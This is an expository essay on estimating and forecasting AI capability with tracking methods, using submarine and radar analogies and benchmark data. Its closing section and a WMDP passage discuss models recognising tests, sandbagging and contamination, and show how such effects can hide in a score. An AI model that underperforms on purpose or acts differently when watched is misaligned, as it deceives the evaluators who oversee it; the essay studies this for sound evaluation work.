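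Predicting results on new tasks is a more demanding check. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* describes an experiment with 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The researchers estimated several abilities for each held-out model from its answers to a few questions, then predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 well-chosen questions, and by less than 6 after 128. The small improvement suggests that most of the remaining error came from features specific to each task, which more questions about general abilities would not reveal. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

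Evaluators can also look for signs that a benchmark measures something unintended. An overall percentage is not enough for this, so *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends publishing the results for each question, which would let others check whether formatting quirks or leaked questions explain the scores.

Spagliardi and colleagues estimate a "safety ability", but most of their safety benchmarks measure a propensity, meaning how a model tends to respond, rather than an ability. WMDP instead tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and the researchers count a wrong answer as safe. A model can therefore get a high safety score because it doesn't know the answers or because it gets them wrong on purpose. The researchers also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model that refuses direct requests for harmful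 help may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

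## Estimating ability when the AI system changes between tests

An evaluator often wants to use old results to estimate the ability of a system that has since changed. Developers release new versions, add tools, rewrite prompts and allow more computing time, and any of these can change the system's ability. To use the old results, the evaluator needs a motion model that allows for such changes.

A ship that can't exceed 20 knots must be within 2,000 yards of its last position after three minutes, and its inertia makes a sudden change of course or speed unlikely. No comparable physical limit applies to an AI system's ability, which may stay the same for weeks and then jump on the day of a release. But developers usually announce a new version, whereas a submarine crew had to work out that a ship had turned.

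How much the old results help depends on how much ability is likely to change between versions. Suppose an evaluator knows a model's ability with a standard error of 0.2 and wants the same precision for its successor. A test that starts from scratch needs about 96 well-matched questions, according to the adaptive testing formulas. Starting from the old estimate reduces this to about 20 if successive versions typically differ by 0.1, but only to about 86 if they typically differ by 0.5.

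### One model during training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Developers test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to see whether training is going well. Questions that suit an early checkpoint will be too easy for a late one.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a training run of 50 checkpoints in which ability rose steadily from −7 to +7, and calculated how informative each question in the HellaSwag benchmark would be along the way. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start of the run, and very hard ones were the most informative at the end.

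Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, therefore gives each checkpoint its own adaptive test. They calibrated the questions with 102 other models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models on six benchmarks. The table compares the results with those of earlier methods that used the same number of questions.

| Questions per benchmark | Movement, earlier method | Movement, Fluid Benchmarking | Ranking error, earlier method | Ranking error, Fluid Benchmarking |
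|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

"Movement" is the total size of the rises and falls between checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run. A steady rise would score about 1. "Ranking error" is the average distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. According to Hofmann and colleagues, estimating ability instead of accuracy improved the rankings, and choosing the questions adaptively made the curves smoother.

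The movement score counts every dip as noise, so a method that correctly detected a temporary loss of ability would score worse. The comparison therefore assumes that training improves a model steadily.

Fluid Benchmarking has no motion model, because it starts each checkpoint's test afresh. Carrying the last estimate forward could reduce the number of questions needed, since neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar. But the estimate would also fall more slowly if training went wrong, and developers test checkpoints partly to detect such problems.

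### One agent under continual revision

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers keep changing its model, prompts and tools, and check it with a 519-question test that takes about three hours. The paper examines whether past runs could make a shorter test accurate enough.

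They had 574 runs from 52 days. They calibrated their methods on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, then used part of each later run to predict its score on the whole test. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions asked | Random sample | Fixed set covering all difficulties | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
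| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Some of this accuracy is automatic, because the 200 questions are part of the 519. But the random sample has the same advantage, and the best adaptive method's error was still about two-fifths lower than the random sample's. Results from the first four weeks remained useful for the next three and a half weeks.

She and Lin also tried reusing old answers. If the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed a question over the previous week, they assumed it would do the same again and skipped the question. This is close to a motion model with no change, and it gave the least accurate scores. The scores were off by 1.54 points even when She and Lin asked 69% of the questions, while scores from a random sample of 67% were off by 0.93.

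Reusing answers ranked the runs much better than it scored them. With a fifth of the questions asked, the scores were off by 7.4 points on average, but their rank correlation with the full results was still about 0.9. Presumably the outdated answers shifted most of the scores in the same direction. These errors would be acceptable to a developer who only wants to know whether today's version beats yesterday's, but not to one who needs the actual success rate.

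She and Lin ended up using the fixed set because it was simpler to run. It also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. This is much better than the 11-point error that Bowyer and colleagues found when they calibrated on weak models and tested strong ones. The difference is probably because successive versions of one agent have more in common. Switching to a much stronger underlying model could still make the calibration inaccurate, so it would be sensible to run the full test after such a change.

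### A common scale for the best models

Forecasters usually follow the frontier, meaning the best models available at each date. A new model from a different developer may take the lead at any time, so this is like tracking whichever ship is at the front of a convoy. The tests also change, because once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and evaluators move to a harder one.

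Ho and colleagues join the old and new benchmarks by applying the two-parameter item response formula to average scores on whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a slope, which replaces a question's discrimination. Models with scores on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%.

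The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend from late 2025 gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028.

Ho and colleagues also relate this scale to time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) calculates it with the same formula, but uses the logarithm of the time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the human time as difficulty, and gives each model its own slope. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed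 about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate therefore hides large differences between tasks of similar length.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). For GPT-5 this gives about 3 hours, which is reasonably close to the measured horizon. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

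### Checking a 2025 trend against 2026 results

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Either rate can serve as a motion model. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon on 6 August 2025, the day METR published it, and uses each rate to project the horizon forward to the dates of two later results.

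| Date of result | Predicted with 210-day doubling | Predicted with 135-day doubling | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | 4.4 hours | 6.3 hours | about 12 hours |
| 20 November 2026 | 10.8 hours | 25.6 hours | about 40 hours |

The February result is for Claude Opus 4.6 and includes METR's March correction. The November result comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, taken here as 40 hours.

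The predictions from both rates were too low. The residuals are easiest to measure in doublings, because the trend is a constant rate of doubling. They are 1.5 doublings in February and 1.9 in November for the slower rate, and 0.9 and 0.6 for the faster rate.

Whether these residuals are large depends on the errors in the observations. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. The February result was consistent with the 135-day rate but was good evidence against the 210-day rate, whose prediction falls below the interval.

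A Kalman filter would have given the new measurement limited weight. If the faster prediction was typically off by half a doubling, the gain would be about 0.22 and the new estimate would be 7.3 hours rather than 12. This happens to be close to the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found for Opus 4.6 after excluding the tasks it had made public.

Cotra (2026) made a much larger correction to her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20. After the Opus 4.6 result, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Her other evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and that AI agents had completed some well-specified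 projects that would take people weeks.

According to Faisal, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon in November would grow to about 52 hours by the end of the year. Cotra would have been right to raise her estimate but raised it too far, as Ergen's machine could when it applied the full correction after a bad look. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer tasks, and Cotra doubted that anyone would be able to measure horizons on the original kind of task by then.

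An error in one result also affects the estimated rate of progress. If the best horizon in February really was 12 hours, it has since doubled about every 157 days, slower than the 2025 rate. If it was 7 hours 11 minutes, it has doubled about every 110 days, faster than the 2025 rate.

### Errors in the measured horizons

METR's results for the strongest models are uncertain mainly because it had few tasks hard enough for them. The suite it used in March 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

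The shape of the fitted curve can affect the estimate as much as the tasks do. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had really failed a few. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had flattened the curve and made it cross the 50% line at a longer task length.

Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they double. Similarly, a crew using the wrong mast height for the ship they're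 tracking would get the wrong range but would still know when it had halved.

A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

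*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks, and used that line to estimate a doubling time of about 6 months. This result is compatible with a flat stretch in the middle, where difficulty barely rises with human time, because a line can fit well from seconds to many hours and still miss that stretch. But a model crossing it would seem to improve faster even if its underlying ability rose at a constant rate.

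In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) extends the objection, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. If so, nobody can safely say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Ship tracking avoids this problem because 100 yards is the same distance everywhere. The objection applies less to forecasts of a particular score or horizon, which can still be right or wrong, than to general claims about speed.

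### Gaps in the forecasting record

A forecaster could try to explain the trend by relating time horizons to the computing power used in training. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected AI systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, to check whether the public evidence would allow this.

| Public record | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
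|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both figures. More records of the same kind wouldn't help much, because METR doesn't test most of the systems with known compute. None of the selected closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

Costa also examined METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks, which METR (2026) said slightly changed the quantity being estimated. Seven systems had results on both versions. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a graph of the new results against the old on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

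With a slope of 1.21, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every 7 months on the old tasks would double every 5.8 months on the new ones, even with the same models. Some of the residual in the February comparison may have the same cause, because METR measured GPT-5 before the revision and Opus 4.6 after it. Seven systems are too few to determine the size of the effect. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems.

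The evidence also comes mostly from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). These results share tasks and methods of analysis, so an error in one may affect many others. Costa chose the systems partly to try to compare compute and capability, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI evaluation.

### What a fitted trend leaves out

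A trend line describes past scores. To use it as a motion model, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the rate to continue and an idea of how much that rate might change. For a ship, inertia is the reason, and the rudder and engines limit the change. For AI, the reasons are economic and technical, such as investment in computing power and the discovery of better training methods.

Ho and colleagues begin to separate these causes. They model capability as a constant times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the methods. They estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed fixed. Growth in compute would therefore account for roughly 0.25 of the 0.55 units. If the logarithm of compute grew half as fast, capability would rise by about 0.43 units a year.

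You can't answer a question like that by fitting a line to past scores. But the answer is very uncertain, because the estimate for better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It also depends on the assumption that better methods help by the same amount at every level of compute.

New methods can also change the rate abruptly. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend forward from September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began releasing reasoning models. They found that the frontier had risen by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

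In simulations, their method detected a real doubling of the rate within two or three months under moderate noise. When the rate had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to decide what to investigate, not as proof.

AI systems may also now be affecting their own rate of improvement, because developers use them for AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent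 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If that assessment is right, a constant rate is the wrong motion model, and allowing for larger random changes would only partly fix it. A Kalman filter assumes that random changes average to zero, but this kind of feedback would keep pushing the rate up. The forecaster would have to add acceleration to the model and estimate it from a short, noisy record.

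A forecast of time horizons could be correct for METR's tasks and still greatly overstate what a company can delegate to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and much real work has neither feature.

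A rough trend is still useful for planning the next test. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a new set of tasks takes six months to build, the best models' horizon will be about three times as long when the tasks are ready. If the horizon is 40 hours now, the new set should include plenty of tasks of around 130 hours, along with some much shorter and longer ones in case the trend changes.

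## Tracking a target that reacts to being observed

The tracking methods described so far allow for a target that changes course between observations, but they assume that observing it does not affect what it does. This was often untrue at sea, because a ship's crew who saw a periscope would try to get away. Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, but the problem is easier to work out for ships and radars.

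### How submarine crews avoided alarming the target

*Current Doctrine Submarines* (USF 25(A)), which the Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet issued in February 1944, told captains to assume the enemy suspected a submarine was near. They were to expect a target that zigzagged at moderate to high speed, had escorts and aircraft to protect it, and would manoeuvre if its crew sighted the submarine or its torpedoes.

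A zigzag and an evasive turn are different problems for a submarine tracking a ship. The ship zigzags whether or not anyone is watching, so observing it does not make the zigzag worse. But it makes an evasive turn because its lookouts have seen or heard something, so every observation adds to the risk of an evasive turn.

The doctrine's periscope rules were meant to reduce that risk. Before raising the periscope, the crew slowed the submarine and pointed the periscope towards the target's expected bearing. They raised it only as far as the waves required and kept each exposure under 30 seconds. The last look before firing usually had to be the longest, and it came when discovery was most likely and would do the most harm. The doctrine allowed this because hits depended on accurate firing bearings. By then, a target at close range also had little time to avoid the torpedoes.

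Echo-ranging, which means sending out a sonar pulse and timing its echo, gave the crew more information than a periscope look, but the enemy was more likely to notice it and might turn away. A single pulse at 2,500 to 3,000 yards could give an accurate range and let the crew correct an error in the target's assumed mast height that repeated periscope looks would not reveal. The doctrine's advice was to send as few pulses as possible, and only late in the approach. An enemy who heard a pulse just before the crew fired might not have time to react.

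These precautions mattered only while the target was unaware. If the crew were certain that the enemy had no suitable receiver, they could use echo-ranging freely. If an escort had clearly found the submarine, the crew no longer needed to hide, and their sonar might help them escape. The main drawback of an active probe is the reaction it provokes, so it does little harm when the target can't react or already has.

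Crews could not easily learn from exercises how strongly an enemy would react. The Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet warned that most practice targets carried similar sonar and their operators were unusually alert during the short exercises. A crew that judged echo-ranging by those results would probably have been too reluctant to use it in war.

The TDC worked best while the target was unaware of the submarine, because it predicted that the target would hold its course and speed. Even a perfect observation could make the next prediction wrong if it revealed the submarine, because the target might then change course or speed.

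### A motion model that includes the probe

For an ordinary target, the motion model gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state alone. For a reactive target, those probabilities also depend on the probe:

ordinary target: P(next state | present state)

reactive target: P(next state | present state, probe)

The vertical bar means "given". A filter can still work if the observer knows how the target reacts, because the observer also knows which probe they used and can use the matching motion model for the next prediction.

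Suppose a ship travelling at 12 knots turns 30 degrees away from the submarine after every periscope look. If the crew assume it holds its course, three minutes later it will be about 600 yards to the side of where they expect it. The error will be in the same direction after every look. If the crew know about the turn, they can remove the error by changing the predicted course by 30 degrees.

Allowing for larger random changes in the state would not solve this problem, because the target always turns away from the submarine. With a higher gain, the filter would follow each turn sooner, but its next prediction would still be wrong in the same direction.

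### Choosing between active and passive looks

The best sequence of probes may start with a less accurate one. Suppose an observer can probe a target twice, and the target starts out exposed. An active probe detects an exposed target 90% of the time but has an 80% chance of making it hide afterwards. A passive probe detects an exposed target 60% of the time and causes no reaction. Either probe detects a hidden target only 10% of the time.

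If the observer uses two active looks, the first produces an expected 0.9 detections. The target then has a 20% chance of still being exposed and an 80% chance of being hidden, so the second look adds an expected 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The table gives the results for all four sequences, assuming that the target's chance of hiding does not depend on whether the look detected it.

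| First look | Second look | Expected detections | Chance of at least one detection | Chance that the second look detects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1.16 | 93% | 26% |
| Passive | Passive | 1.20 | 84% | 60% |
| Active | Passive | 1.10 | 92% | 20% |
| Passive | Active | 1.50 | 96% | 90% |

Observing passively first and then actively is best by every measure, because the target reacts too late to spoil either observation. The same reasoning supports saving the sonar pulse until just before firing.

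The other rankings depend on what the observer wants. Two passive looks produce slightly more detections on average than two active ones, but are more likely to miss the target completely. If the target's chance of hiding were below 37.5%, two active looks would produce the most detections.

### What it means to find nothing

The target's reaction also affects how much an observer can conclude from a failed search. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is an even chance that a target is present. If it is present, it starts exposed, and once it hides it stays hidden. The looks never produce false alarms. The table shows the probability that a target is present after five looks have found nothing.

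| Looks used | Probability that a target is present |
|---|---|
| Five active, if the observer ignores the reaction | 0.001% |
| Five active, if the observer allows for the reaction | 5.1% |
| Five passive | 1.0% |
| Four passive, then one active | 0.3% |

If the first active look misses the target, it probably also makes the target hide, so the next four looks have little chance of finding it. An observer who ignores this reaction treats each look as an independent 90% chance of detection and, after five looks find nothing, becomes almost certain that nothing is there. Five passive looks that find nothing are better evidence of absence, even though each one is less sensitive.

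The observer doesn't need to know the reaction exactly. If they thought the target had a 40% chance of hiding after an active look, when the true chance was 80%, they would calculate a 2.7% probability that it was present. That is about half the correct figure, but much closer to it than 0.001% is.

### Simulated targets that hide

In practice an observer must plan many observations and may not know whether the target is already hiding. Kreucher, Blatt and colleagues (2006) studied this problem in *Adaptive multi-modality sensor scheduling for detection and tracking of smart targets*, using simulated ground vehicles and an aircraft. The vehicles could detect the aircraft's radar and hide under trees. The ground there was harder to cross, so they tended to come out when the radar stopped. The aircraft also had a passive sensor, such as an infrared camera, which was less accurate but did not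 alert them.

The first task was to decide whether a vehicle was present in an area. The model had three states: no vehicle, an exposed vehicle and a hidden one. An active look at an exposed vehicle had an 80% chance of making it hide. A hidden vehicle had a 30% chance of coming out after a passive look, but only 10% after an active one.

After each look, the method multiplied the probability of each state by how likely the reading was in that state. It then moved some probability between "exposed" and "hidden" according to the kind of look, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the ordinary loop of prediction and correction, with a separate motion model for each kind of look.

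Kreucher and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which finds good actions by trial and error, to decide which sensor to use. They trained the program on 20,000 simulated sequences and rewarded it for a correct decision, slightly less for each step of delay. The policy used the passive sensor while it was uncertain and switched to the active one only when it was nearly ready to decide. It never used a third sensor, which was worse than the main active one and more likely to make vehicles hide. The policy's advantage over choosing actions at random was largest when the initial uncertainty was greatest.

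The second task was to follow vehicles after finding them. The active sensor now detected an exposed vehicle 90% of the time and the passive one 50%. By the paper's formula, either sensor had about a 1% chance of detecting a hidden vehicle. In one simulation, an active look always made the vehicle hide, and a hidden vehicle had a 20% chance of coming out after each passive look. In another, an active look made the vehicle hide 90% of the time, and the chance of coming out after each passive look was 33%.

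The researchers compared the learned policy with four simpler ones. One chose sensors and directions at random, and another always chose the observation expected to provide the most information immediately. The other two were versions of these that used only the passive sensor. In 1,000 test runs of each simulation, the learned policy tracked the vehicles at least as accurately as the best of the four.

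Choosing the most informative next look is a poor policy here, as a rough calculation shows. That policy always chose the active sensor. In the simulation where active looks always made the vehicle hide, the vehicle would stay hidden for as long as those looks continued. If the aircraft switched to passive looks after one active look, the vehicle would stay hidden for an average of five passive looks. Compared with a passive look, the active look would add 0.4 expected detections but lead to about 2.4 fewer detections later. This assumes that the sensor always points at the right place, so it leaves out the benefit of finding the vehicle early.

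The results show how well an observer can perform when it trains on simulated reactions that match those in the test. The vehicles also followed fixed probabilities and never learned to anticipate the aircraft's policy.

*An Index Policy Based on Sarsa and Q-learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know the reaction probabilities in advance. In its simulations, targets turned or accelerated when an active radar tracked them and gradually returned to steady motion when only passive radars did. There were fewer active radars than targets, so the program learned from experience how much an active radar would improve the long-term tracking of each target compared with a passive one, and assigned the active radars to the targets with the largest estimated improvement.

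In simulations, this method soon performed almost as well as a standard policy given the true probabilities. Its task was easier than a submarine crew's in an important way, because it treated each target's current type of motion as known. It also had many chances to learn, whereas a crew that provoked a real ship might not get to observe it again.

### Switching an active sensor on and off

An observer can also vary when they use an active sensor. Bache (2013), in *The Passive and Active Periods for the Intermittent Use*, examines a ship hunting a submarine that can hear the ship's sonar before the sonar can detect it. Leaving the sonar on all the time gives the submarine plenty of warning, but the ship finds nothing if the sonar is always off. Switching it on from time to time lets the submarine come closer before it realises it needs to escape.

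In the worked example, the ship travels at 20 knots and can detect the submarine from 4 nautical miles away. The submarine travels at 9 knots and can hear the ship from 8 miles away when the sonar is on, but only from 4.5 miles when it is off.

Bache measures success by the width of the path from which the submarine cannot escape. The path is 0.91 miles wide if the submarine is warned at 8 miles, and 5.29 miles wide if it is warned at 4.5 miles. The wider path applies only when the sonar comes on after a quiet period, during which the ship can't detect anything. Over time, the best schedule gives an average width of 1.16 miles, 27% more than continuous use. Its quiet periods average about 19 minutes, each followed by about 11 minutes with the sonar on.

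The benefit would be larger if the submarine could hear the sonar from farther away. If it could hear the sonar from more than about 8.9 miles, a submarine that always took the best escape route could avoid a ship that used its sonar continuously, but a ship that used it intermittently could still catch the submarine.

The calculation assumes that the submarine does not know the schedule. If it did, it could move away before the sonar came on again. The Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet advised submarines to use one type of radar for 5 seconds at a time, then leave it off for an irregular period of 40 to 70 seconds. An enemy would presumably find this pattern harder to detect or anticipate.

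### Probing an adversary's sensors

A target may also be tracking the observer, and its reactions can reveal how well it does so. *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy, 2019) describes inverse filtering, a method that estimates what an adversary's filter has inferred about the observer, rather than the target's state.

One example is a drone flying near an enemy radar. The radar measures the drone's position with some error, updates its estimate and acts on it, for instance by redirecting its beam. The drone's operators know the drone's true position and can observe the radar's actions with some error. They want to infer the radar's estimate of the drone's position and how accurate its sensor is.

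If the radar uses a Kalman filter, its estimate changes according to this rule:

new estimate = (1 − gain) × predicted position + gain × (true position + sensor error)

Operators who know the radar's motion model, observation model and variances can calculate its gain without seeing its observations. They can then run a second Kalman filter in which the state is the radar's estimate and the observations are the radar's actions.

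If the operators do not know the radar's accuracy, they can estimate it from how strongly the radar responds to the drone's movements. Suppose the radar's filter is set for a random drift of about 20 yards between measurements, and its gain has settled. The drone then makes a sudden move of 100 yards. If the beam shifts by 50 yards on average over repeated trials, the gain is 0.5 and the sensor's typical error is about 28 yards. If it shifts by only 20 yards, the gain is 0.2 and the typical error is about 89 yards.

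Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy estimate the accuracy by finding the value that makes the observed actions most likely. They also consider which drone movements would give the most precise estimate, much as a submarine crew chooses a manoeuvre to reveal a ship's range. They note that similar models describe teaching, where an instructor uses exam answers to estimate what a student knows and how well the student learns.

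The method assumes that the adversary does not know it is being probed. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy call this a simplification and say that a reactive radar would try to confuse the estimate, which would turn the problem into a game.

In the example, the operators of a radar with a typical error of 28 yards could make its beam respond as if the gain were 0.2. The drone's operators would then conclude that the typical error was 89 yards, and more trials would make them more confident in that wrong answer. To correct it, they would need a model of how the radar's operators behave when they suspect a probe. A better model of how the radar's accuracy changes over time would not help, because its accuracy would not have changed.

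That model is hard to build because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the drone's operators knew that every radar pretended to have a gain of 0.2, they would learn nothing from that response. If they thought that only some radars pretended, they would have to estimate how many. The radar's operators would want to know that estimate before deciding whether pretending was worthwhile.

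### Allowing the adversary to respond

Some later work relaxes other assumptions. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the observer knows the adversary's motion model. It shows that, under certain conditions, two different models cannot produce the same updates to the adversary's estimates, so those updates can reveal the right model. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) extends inverse filtering to nonlinear relationships and unknown systems. Neither change deals with an adversary who deliberately gives misleading responses, and *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) leaves that kind of game to future research.

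*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers a radar designed to mislead whoever is probing it. The prober uses a method from economics that infers a shopper's preferences from what they buy at different prices. The prober sends the radar a series of probes and works out which goals would make every response the best one available. Several goals usually fit, and the true one normally fits by a wide margin.

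The radar hides its goal by choosing slightly worse responses, so that its true goal only just fits them. It picks the responses that do this with the smallest loss of performance. In numerical examples, Pattanayak and colleagues found that a small loss was enough to hide the radar's strategy to a large extent. But the prober in these examples does not suspect that the radar is hiding anything. The researchers considered a full game, in which the prober would choose its probes with the deception in mind, but said it might not have a single stable solution.

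*Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) lets the prober plan further ahead. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the follower tries to copy the leader's path at a different scale, which the leader wants to learn. If the leader moves 10 units, followers with scales of 0.8 and 0.9 aim for positions only 1 unit apart. If it moves 100 units, they aim for positions 10 units apart, which are easier to distinguish despite random errors. But the leader also has its own route to follow, so it must balance this against learning more about the follower.

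The follower makes its actions partly random to hide its intentions. However, because the model uses continuous time, the random choices average out and do not affect the path the leader sees. The follower also does not know what the leader is trying to learn. The model is therefore useful for designing informative probes, but it is a weak test of whether they would work against a target that is good at hiding.

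*Remote Estimation Games with Random Walk Processes* (Dokme, Velicheti and colleagues, 2024) models a game between an attacker and a defender who each face uncertainty. It accounts for both the penalty for sampling and the information that sampling leaks. To keep the game manageable, the analysis covers only policies that sample at random according to a fixed rule. The game involves monitoring a quantity that changes at random, though, not measuring an ability that the other side is trying to hide.

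## How AI systems and their developers react to tests

A crew that saw a periscope could only change what their ship did next, but an AI test can cause more kinds of reaction, some of them from the system's developers. A model may recognise the test and behave differently, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The test's questions or answers may also reach the model through training data, stored memory or a web search, which is known as contamination. Developers may train towards the test, so that scores rise faster than wider ability.

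Each reaction breaks a different assumption behind the loop of prediction and correction.

| Reaction | Assumption it breaks | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test and behaving differently | The model behaves in tests as it does in real use | Up or down |
| Sandbagging | The model is trying | Down |
| Contamination | Using or publishing a question does not change the state | Up |
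| Training towards the test | The questions are still a fair sample of the wider ability | Up |

These effects can cancel out. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each benchmark question correctly, but a fifth of the answers have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score rises from 50% to 60%. If it also deliberately misses one in six of the questions it would otherwise get right, its score falls back to 50%, and neither effect is visible in the total.

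### How well models recognise a test

A model's suspicion that it is in a test biases the score only if the suspicion changes what the model does. If suspicion has the same effect in tests as in real use, then:

test score − success rate in use = (share of tests suspected − share of real tasks suspected) × change in success rate caused by suspicion

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 83% of tests and 50% of real tasks, and this suspicion lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points. Its success rate will be about 3 points lower on tests than in real use. If it were suspicious equally often in both, the two rates would match.

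*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, the researchers asked the model closed questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. For each model, they chose the combination of up to five questions, from a pool of 20, that best separated tests from real use on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score was the share of these questions to which the model answered "test".

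The main result is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guessed would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. Calling everything a test does not improve a model's result.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
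| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Four open-weight models got between 0.78 and 0.81. Recognition therefore seems to improve as models do, though it is still far from perfect.

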